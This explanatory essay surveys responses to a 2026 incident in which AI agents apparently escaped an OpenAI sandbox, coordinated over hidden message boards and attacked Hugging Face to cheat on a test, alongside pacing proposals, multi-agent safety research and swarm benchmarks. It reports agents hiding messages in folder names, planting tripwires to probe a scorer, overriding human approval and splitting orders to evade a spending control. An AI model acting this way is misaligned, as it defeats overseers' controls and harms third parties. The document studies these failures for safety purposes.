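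The open letter's signatories asked for mechanisms to be prepared for later use, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted that the request was not for a stop or a pause. The signatories did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large it would be or who would decide. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this might reflect the regulatory climate. Weeks earlier, the government had restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

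The letter's vagueness probably also helped it collect signatures, since people who wanted to slow down at once and people who only wanted the option could both sign. The letter is good evidence that many insiders feel trapped by competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem, saying that no company could risk slowing down alone. But the letter is much weaker evidence that more than a thousand insiders would support any particular slowdown.

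### Amodei's plan of September

Six weeks later, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. He wanted companies to start slowing down, and proposed three steps that they and governments could take in any order.

A company would begin by giving outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The July investigation had the same weakness, since OpenAI set its limits and excluded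 the models' training, which an embedded evaluator could have been watching all along.

Anthropic committed to this step at once (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and in October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR.

The other steps depend on more than one company. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, to the extent that each side could check the other's compliance. Meanwhile, he wants the United States to keep its export controls.

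### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill.

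Such a company would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine its models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a training run, internal use or a public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

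The rules on training and internal use matter most for swarms. OpenAI never meant to release IM1, so a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered the model behind most of the July attack.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei sees as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. He thinks models may soon be capable of this, and that any company that let them do it would be reckless.

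He proposes a waiting period as a middle option. After developing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. People and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the last principle as a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has made the model safer. Thresholds come closest to the original argument because they tie the pace of development directly to the gap between capability and control, but someone would have to measure that gap.

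Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says states should be free to go further in most areas, and companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic has begun an experimental waiting period of its own, but of only 14 days. The Straits Times saw the gap between that and the 60 to 90 days as a sign of how hard it is to put safety first while investors expect new models.

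### How much slower

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

Others who want a slowdown think this is far too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. Only if that failed, and China seemed determined to race, would he resume, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain:

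| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from the group's own forecasting model, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait also generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining has even less effect. In Lifland's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial"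 for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to do it without an international deal. Modest delays within the United States could be worth a lot if Amodei is right, but are mainly useful as practice if Lifland is. Neither has a reliable way of measuring how close researchers are to knowing how to align such systems.

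The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

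OpenAI's leaders have suggested limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it develops. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the day of Amodei's second essay. Under their proposal, these limits could change over time.

### A limit on the number of agents

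None of Amodei's five principles limits how many agents a company may run together. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents and called for a slowdown months before Amodei did, thinks this is the limit that matters. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), he argues that large swarms should be illegal.

Davenport argues that agents behave well and accurately only when a person stays involved in their work, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. He also thinks that larger groups tend to misbehave more. Besides the July attack, he points to OpenAI agents that attacked the code-sharing site RubyGems and broke into a German programming site in May, and to others that got into Australian government websites. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. The researchers consider ease of monitoring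 the most important condition for governing a swarm. Davenport would rely on people for that monitoring, while the researchers expect agents to monitor one another but admit that nobody yet knows how to make this work.

OpenAI's mathematics project provides a rough check on his number. If about 10,000 agents were running throughout, each sent around three messages and produced nearly 150,000 tokens an hour. A person could easily read the messages from ten agents, but even one agent's full output was several times more than anyone can read in that time.

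Davenport's limit would also have outlawed that project, along with much smaller ones, such as forty subagents fixing forty bugs in an online shop. It still might not have covered the July attack, since OpenAI never meant those agents to work as a group. To cover that case, a law would have to limit the number of agents that could reach one another, including through routes their developer didn't know about. A limit on numbers also wouldn't slow the training of more capable models, so a company could obey it and still end up with ten much more dangerous agents.

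### Whether to stay at a frontier company

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, agrees with Amodei about the danger. In his September speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he warned that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, contrary to instructions. Bengio says that Altman and Amodei gave the Council very similar speeches, but he doesn't trust their companies to act on the warning. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked their safety-minded staff to leave.

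Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must reach it before less responsible rivals. He says no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate them in time, even though the companies are asking for regulation. Amodei's November plan, by contrast, depends on Congress.

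He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has a stake in their decision because LawZero, the non-profit he founded, needs staff. It aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

Amodei's strategy requires such people to keep joining. He calls it a "race to the top," in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and succeeds commercially, pushing its rivals to copy those practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

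Both men therefore think that companies respond to where talented people choose to work, but they disagree about what happens when those people leave. If a company replaces them with people who care less about safety, it may build the next model just as quickly but less carefully. Bengio's plan works only if so many people leave that the companies struggle to replace them, or if places like LawZero make enough progress to make up for the safety work no longer being done inside the companies.

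## The case for better safeguards instead of a slower pace

A slower pace would not have closed the hole in OpenAI's package store. By July, IM1 already existed, OpenAI had chosen to test it with the hacking filters off, and some of its staff had seen agents leaving messages for one another. Several security specialists therefore blame the way OpenAI ran the test. Other researchers think the more basic mistake is checking agents one at a time when they will work in groups. Some critics of pacing mainly distrust the companies proposing it. Not all of these people oppose a slowdown, but they would make other changes first.

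### A badly secured test

On 1 July 2026, a week before the agents' largest message board appeared, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a conference talk on how the company isolates its agents. According to the technology news site The Stack, he warned that a model might try to help "in an overzealous fashion" and seize administrator control of a machine. He recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel (the core of an operating system). Methods that use fewer computing resources let many sandboxes share one kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel may reach the whole machine. An agent that takes over a microVM's kernel still has to break through the virtualisation software around it.

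OpenAI's first disclosures suggest that these walls held. The agents left through the package store, which OpenAI had deliberately connected to the sandboxes. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents could get software without this connection by asking a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a read-only location. He said high-security tests routinely use a hardware data diode, which physically lets data travel in only one direction. He also thought proper monitoring would have alerted OpenAI the moment an agent got out.

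Keirstead's first suggestion fits what investigators later learned, since agents could not have left messages in a store they could only read. But making a store truly read-only can be hard. The newsletter writer Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, points out that the agent behind the largest board had no permission to write to the rebuilt store, but found it could still create folders and put its messages in their names. A data diode that let data only into the sandbox would have stopped this too, since folder names are outgoing data.

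SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes an earlier weakness in an OpenAI sandbox, which the security company Check Point reported privately and OpenAI fixed in February. There was no sign that anyone had exploited it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes from the July attack that security teams should stop trying to predict a frontier model's behaviour, because nobody can list everything it might try. It recommends that they limit what the model is able to do and use something outside the model to enforce those limits.

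This explains how the agents got out, but not why they went to Hugging Face. They went there to cheat on the test, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Many agents carried on even after writing that the attack was outside their task. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned after earlier tests that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. That warning was about the model as well as the sandbox.

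The case at the UK's AI Security Institute is an even bigger problem for the engineering view, because the agents there were allowed to use the internet and had no barrier to break through. A data diode doesn't help when an agent's job requires the internet, as many useful jobs do. Safeguards then have to separate permitted from forbidden actions on the same website, which is much harder than cutting a connection.

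*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that language models extend whatever plot their context has begun, so some people would object to saying that the agents "chose" anything. According to the paper, a person who keeps failing at a task can step back and ask whether it makes sense, but a model can't. The attack would then show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a will of their own. This describes most of the July agents quite well, since they kept working on impossible questions for days, but a few called the attack unethical and refused to join, so "can't" is probably too strong. Either way, a model trained to persist no matter what will do the same in the next sandbox.

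### Making the group safe

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". This well-known sentence is about the easiest case, in which one organisation controls every agent and nobody is attacking.

One of their invented examples, retold by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, shows how this can happen without any agent malfunctioning. A company has one agent to keep products in stock and another to limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months' supply of a product that sometimes sells out. The cash agent starts delaying its orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The stock agent responds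 by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999, and the company loses a spending control.

People have already exploited the same gap deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the hackers had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless, which Claude subagents then carried out. Even a model that reliably refuses harmful requests offers little protection if every copy receives only requests that look harmless.

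Reid and colleagues want organisations to test the whole system in stages, from controlled scenarios through simulations and sandboxes to small pilots. The system would move to the next stage only with enough evidence that it is reliable and safe. Gilbert + Tobin lists some of the measurements this would need. Testers could ask agents to bet on what the others will do next, then compare the bets with what happens. They could also count how often an agent abandons a correct answer to agree with a wrong majority. Like the Cloud Security Alliance, Reid and colleagues would prioritise limiting agents' actions over trying to read their reasoning, for instance by requiring a person to authorise any transfer of money.

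Staged testing is also a form of pacing, because a company that waits for evidence before each stage will release its agents later, much as it would under Amodei's capability thresholds. But Reid and colleagues' evidence concerns one group of agents in one setting, so a company can delay a risky deployment without delaying the next model.

Hammond and colleagues cover a wider range of cases, including agents with different owners. They recommend testing models for abilities that matter only when agents interact, such as colluding or jointly overriding safeguards, and then checking whether the tests predict what happens in real use. They also want secure protocols that let agents know which other agents to trust. Judging by the "GO" messages of July, such a protocol would have to verify a sender's authority as well as its identity. Their other technical ideas include getting agents to reward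 one another for cooperating. Their governance measures include restrictions on development and deployment, so they don't treat technical safeguards as an alternative to regulation.

Developers had done little of this testing by the summer of 2026. Anderson looked at system cards, the safety documents companies publish with new models, and found only some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulation called Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. The gap he describes is easy to check, but his agreement with Hammond and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because he works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their work.

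It is also unclear who is liable when a group causes harm that no single agent caused. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) put one possible answer to the philosopher Christian List, who argues that collectives such as companies and states are best understood as agents with their own goals. If that applies to swarms, the law might treat a swarm somewhat like a company. Unlike a company, however, the group that attacked Hugging Face had no assets or address, so any penalty in a case like that would have to fall on the developer.

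Other writers worry most about agents that no single developer controls. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares them to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and by the afternoon only the ten that kept fishing have a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour would be unpredictable even if each agent were aligned separately. They still consider it essential to train safe agents, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact, because agents so far lack the reputations and laws that restrain people.

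In *Who governs the swarm?*, the physicist Baronchelli (2026) likewise thinks that the question of whether a single model behaves well is "the wrong size" for a world where agents bargain with other people's agents. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something like the arrangement in markets, where different institutions hold different powers and anyone harmed can reach someone able to correct the harm.

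These arguments concern the future more than the July attack, in which one company owned every agent. A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* objected that the attack needed no group dynamic. The commenter argued that each agent put its goal ahead of obeying the law or avoiding damage, so the priority should be to fix the individual agents. Anderson concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers may have encouraged a tendency it already had. But they also shared working exploits, without which some agents might have failed. Better individual agents would have helped in July. The disagreement is over whether they would always be enough, a question that a mathematical result now addresses.

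### When agents that accept correction stop accepting it

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that two agents that are each corrigible alone can both override the same human when they work together. It built on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which studied a single agent.

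In the single-agent game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or block the action. The person knows how good the action is, but the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent thinks the action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting is then worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5, because a perfectly rational person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason of its own to accept correction.

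People make mistakes, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person approves an action of value *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where β measures how erratic the person is. When β is 1, an action worth 1 gets approval about 73% of the time. The agent's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They show that the agent waits for approval exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is too confident in its own estimate to risk the person's mistakes.

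They then add a second agent. Both agents decide at the same moment, without communicating, and each knows what the other believes. One person oversees both, and everyone receives the same real payoff, so nobody has a selfish reason to misbehave. The group counts as corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its own choice alone, and if no Nash equilibrium has an agent that would rather not wait.

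In the example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. A marketing manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes makes the wrong decision. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent is mildly optimistic about its own campaign (a mean of 0.48) and equally pessimistic about the other's (−0.48). The table gives the profit each agent expects from each combination, with agent 1's figure first.

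| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (expected profit 0.49) to launching (0.48), so it is corrigible on its own. The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back, because waiting would leave it with −0.18 instead of −0.10. In the only stable outcome, both agents override the manager, although each would expect a profit of about 0.4 if both waited.

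The risk for each agent is that the manager will mistakenly run only the other agent's campaign. When agent 1 was alone, it compared running its own campaign with doing nothing. Now that agent 2 is launching too, agent 1 compares running both campaigns with running only agent 2's, which it thinks is bad. The difference agent 1's launch makes has a mean of 0.384 and, if the two values are independent, a variance of 0.32. With that variance, agent 1 would wait only if the mean were no higher than 0.16. Agent 2's presence has therefore made agent 1 too confident to wait, even though agent 1's beliefs and its attitude to the manager haven't changed.

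The problem disappears when the group's payoff is just the sum of the agents' contributions. Agent 2's part then cancels out of every comparison agent 1 makes, so any number of corrigible agents will form a corrigible group. Forty subagents fixing forty unrelated bugs would be close to this case. But even a small departure from this can bring the problem back. If an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 and running both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, over the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs.

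In a simpler example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two rival nations, each with an agent that detects a threat to undersea cables. Each nation's payoff is 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent should do what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. A trusted hotline could lead both agents to wait. In the advertising example, by contrast, agent 1 would gain by breaking a promise to wait, unless the conversation also changed its beliefs.

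The result means that companies can't infer a group's safety from tests of single agents. It doesn't estimate how often real groups fail, and language models may not weigh expected payoffs as the agents in the paper do. It also doesn't model the July attack, in which agents communicated constantly and acted without human approval. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that payoffs are roughly additive, or rewarding agents for waiting together. A company could try either change at any pace of development.

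### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published five days after Amodei's first essay, Karpf argues that Amodei should not be the one to decide. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

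Karpf's most detailed objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects something like Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. He would rather see government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

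Amodei's November plan addresses much of this by putting the rules into law, so Anthropic could no longer withdraw from the arrangement whenever it liked. But a legal duty to admit evaluators doesn't settle who pays them. Even the investigators at OpenAI, who took no fee, admitted they were influenced by wanting companies to keep inviting such teams. They did get OpenAI to hand over missing transcripts, though they had no legal power to demand them.

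David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, often through costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei's plan doesn't fit that pattern well, because it would cover only companies at or near the frontier and let states impose stricter rules in most areas. The waiting period would also bind whichever company had just built a much better model, which could easily be Anthropic.

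Karpf worries about a subtler form of capture. Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators permanent access, so a law requiring it would add fewer costs for Anthropic than for a rival that hadn't promised it. That doesn't make it a bad law. A better test of capture is whether the government could tighten the rules over Anthropic's objections, which will depend more on the text of a bill than on Amodei's motives.

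### Whether delay would hurt defenders

The abilities that let agents attack computer systems also help people defend them, so delaying better models could delay better defences. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that a filter trained to flag malicious content can't distinguish a defender studying an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

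Willison was writing about access to models, not the pace of development, and the episode is weak evidence against slower training. Hugging Face's staff needed a provider to let them use an existing model, not a better one that had yet to be invented. Companies could give trusted defenders that access while training more slowly. Amodei's waiting period, as he describes it, would stop a company from using a new model to build its successors, but the company could still use it to find security flaws.

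The argument is stronger against holding back public releases. OpenAI never released IM1, so when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the defenders could not use the same model. If companies delayed public releases but kept running new models internally, outsiders would have to defend themselves with even older models.

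## Whether agents achieve more together than apart

Testing a group of agents costs much more than testing one, so developers need a reason to do it. Testing a single agent reveals most of what matters if a swarm only adds up what its members could do separately. But if agents can do things together that none of them could do alone, single-agent tests understate the danger, and a company could release a model without knowing what a few hundred copies of it can do. On most tests published in 2026, agents that communicate achieve little more than the same computing power would achieve without communication. There are exceptions, which may include breaking into a company's servers.

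### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's vulnerability search, in which 45 agents shared a forum, comes fairly close to a direct test. The swarm ran on Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Anthropic compared it with its existing method for scanning open-source software, in which agents search separate sections of code without communicating. Those agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

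The swarm used about 102,000 tokens per flaw, a third of the separate agents' 310,000, but it also had more code to search. The separate agents had instructions to look only in each project's core directories, while the swarm could look anywhere. About half of the swarm's findings came from outside the core.

The other half is about 133 flaws, or one per roughly 203,000 tokens even if we count all 27 million of the swarm's tokens, including those it spent outside the core. The swarm is still ahead, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of three. The separate agents' 21 flaws are also a small sample. With a bit more luck, the agents might have found 30, or one per roughly 217,000 tokens. Anthropic gives no exact figures for the core code and says only that the two methods seem comparable there.

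The swarm and the separate agents found only 12 of the same flaws. The swarm missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. Trying both methods would therefore give a fuller count of the flaws a model can find.

The experiment also changed two things at once, letting the swarm's agents both communicate and choose where to look. A third group that could look anywhere but not communicate would have shown which change mattered. The choice of model probably mattered more than either, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. Anthropic still predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually outperform separate ones at this kind of search.

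### Building one program

Agents looking for flaws can ignore one another without doing much harm, but agents writing a single program can do a lot of harm that way, as Anthropic's game-building experiment shows. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

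The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the pull requests.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they hardly worked together. A typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files. Sonnet is a mid-range line, so the ability to share work doesn't simply follow from general ability.

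These measurements cover the agents' activity but not the quality of their work. Anthropic didn't report what a single agent would have built in the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Sonnet 5's teamwork was worth the effort.

Another of Anthropic's experiments did include a single agent for comparison. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups on the other models in only 17 to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Groups went wrong because agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press the point once the others agreed.

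### Comparisons at equal computing power

Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing power as one, but a single agent would also do better with ten times as much. Many studies ignore this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies that compared groups with single agents. In 123 comparisons, the group beat one agent answering once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine the answers, usually by majority vote. Against these stronger baselines, the groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average.

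One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the illusion arises. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a vote among their first answers, before any debate, raised it to 74.7%. The debate also used far more tokens. If each answer is about as long as the question, five agents that answer, read one another's answers and answer again use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

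Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all agents start with the same information and can't gather more, they can't gain any by talking to each other. Talking may still help them reason better, but it uses computing power that could go to more thinking or more attempts. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, similarly found that one agent matched or beat groups with the same thinking budget on questions that require chaining several facts together. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context, which is more likely on very long tasks.

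Those studies mostly concern agents that discuss questions. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team, with a chief executive agent that can hire up to eight specialists. They compared the full team with a single agent that had to produce as many tokens, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model picked the best answer. The table gives scores in per cent on five of their tests.

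| Test | One agent | Team | One agent, same tokens as the team | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

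The team did best on professional work and research reports, where agents can divide a job and combine the parts. Separate agents did best at finding obscure facts, because only one of them has to find the answer and the right answer is easy to recognise. On the command-line tasks, the team did worse than one agent working normally. Where the team beat a single agent, using extra tokens without teamwork gave about four fifths of the same gain. Averaged over 14 tests, the team scored less than a point higher than the eight separate agents.

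The team's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. The team finished an olympiad proof in 48 minutes instead of 132.

The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 tests each, possibly because they had not been trained to use it. Bigger teams don't always do better. A team with four specialists scored 45.2% on the olympiad proofs, while one with eight scored 39.0%.

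Better management may improve even untrained teams. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that tracks which tasks depend on which and passes on a result only after checking it. The system solved 74.4% of planning problems, compared with 60.7% for OpenAI's Codex and 59.0% for Codex's "ultra" configuration, which distributes the work. Poor management can also waste the time saved by working in parallel. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most work in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only moderate parallelism.

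### Tasks that need a group

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) explain why some tasks gain more than others when agents work together. They distinguish between searching for something that any agent could find and combining information that no agent has in full.

Suppose each agent in a search has a probability *p* of succeeding alone. If *N* agents search separately, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10%, at least one of four agents succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds 81% of the time. Communication can improve on this only by keeping agents from repeating one another's work or by directing them to more promising places to search.

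If a task requires combining information and each of *N* agents holds one piece, agents working separately will always fail, however many there are. One agent has to receive the other *N* − 1 pieces. If each transfer works with probability *q*, independently of the rest, that agent gets everything with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). When *q* is 90%, this probability is 73% for four agents but only 21% for sixteen. Although adding agents makes a search easier, it makes combining information harder unless the agents also communicate more reliably.

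Jha and colleagues trained very small models on both kinds of task in groups of four. In the search task, agents looked for the exit of a branching maze. Groups that could communicate repeated nearly 50% less work and did up to 9.4 percentage points better than the same number of separate agents with the same training and token budgets. In the other task, each agent received one number, and the group had to list all the numbers in order. Groups of eight solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative. Coordination can therefore improve results at equal computing power, at least on simple tasks designed to require it.

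The July swarm faced both kinds of task. Nearly all of its agents were copies of one model, but they had worked in different sandboxes and learned different things, so their conversation could add information, unlike a debate over one exam question. They were also searching, and a login that one agent found was immediately useful to hundreds of others.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The most convincing example involves the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so no agent could watch its own answer being scored. One agent realised that it could leave behind a "tripwire", a script that would detect when a process opened the flag file and post details of that process to the message board. The agent gained nothing and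 risked failing its own task if the script malfunctioned, but the others learned something about the scorer. Agents posted about 350 messages connected with tripwires.

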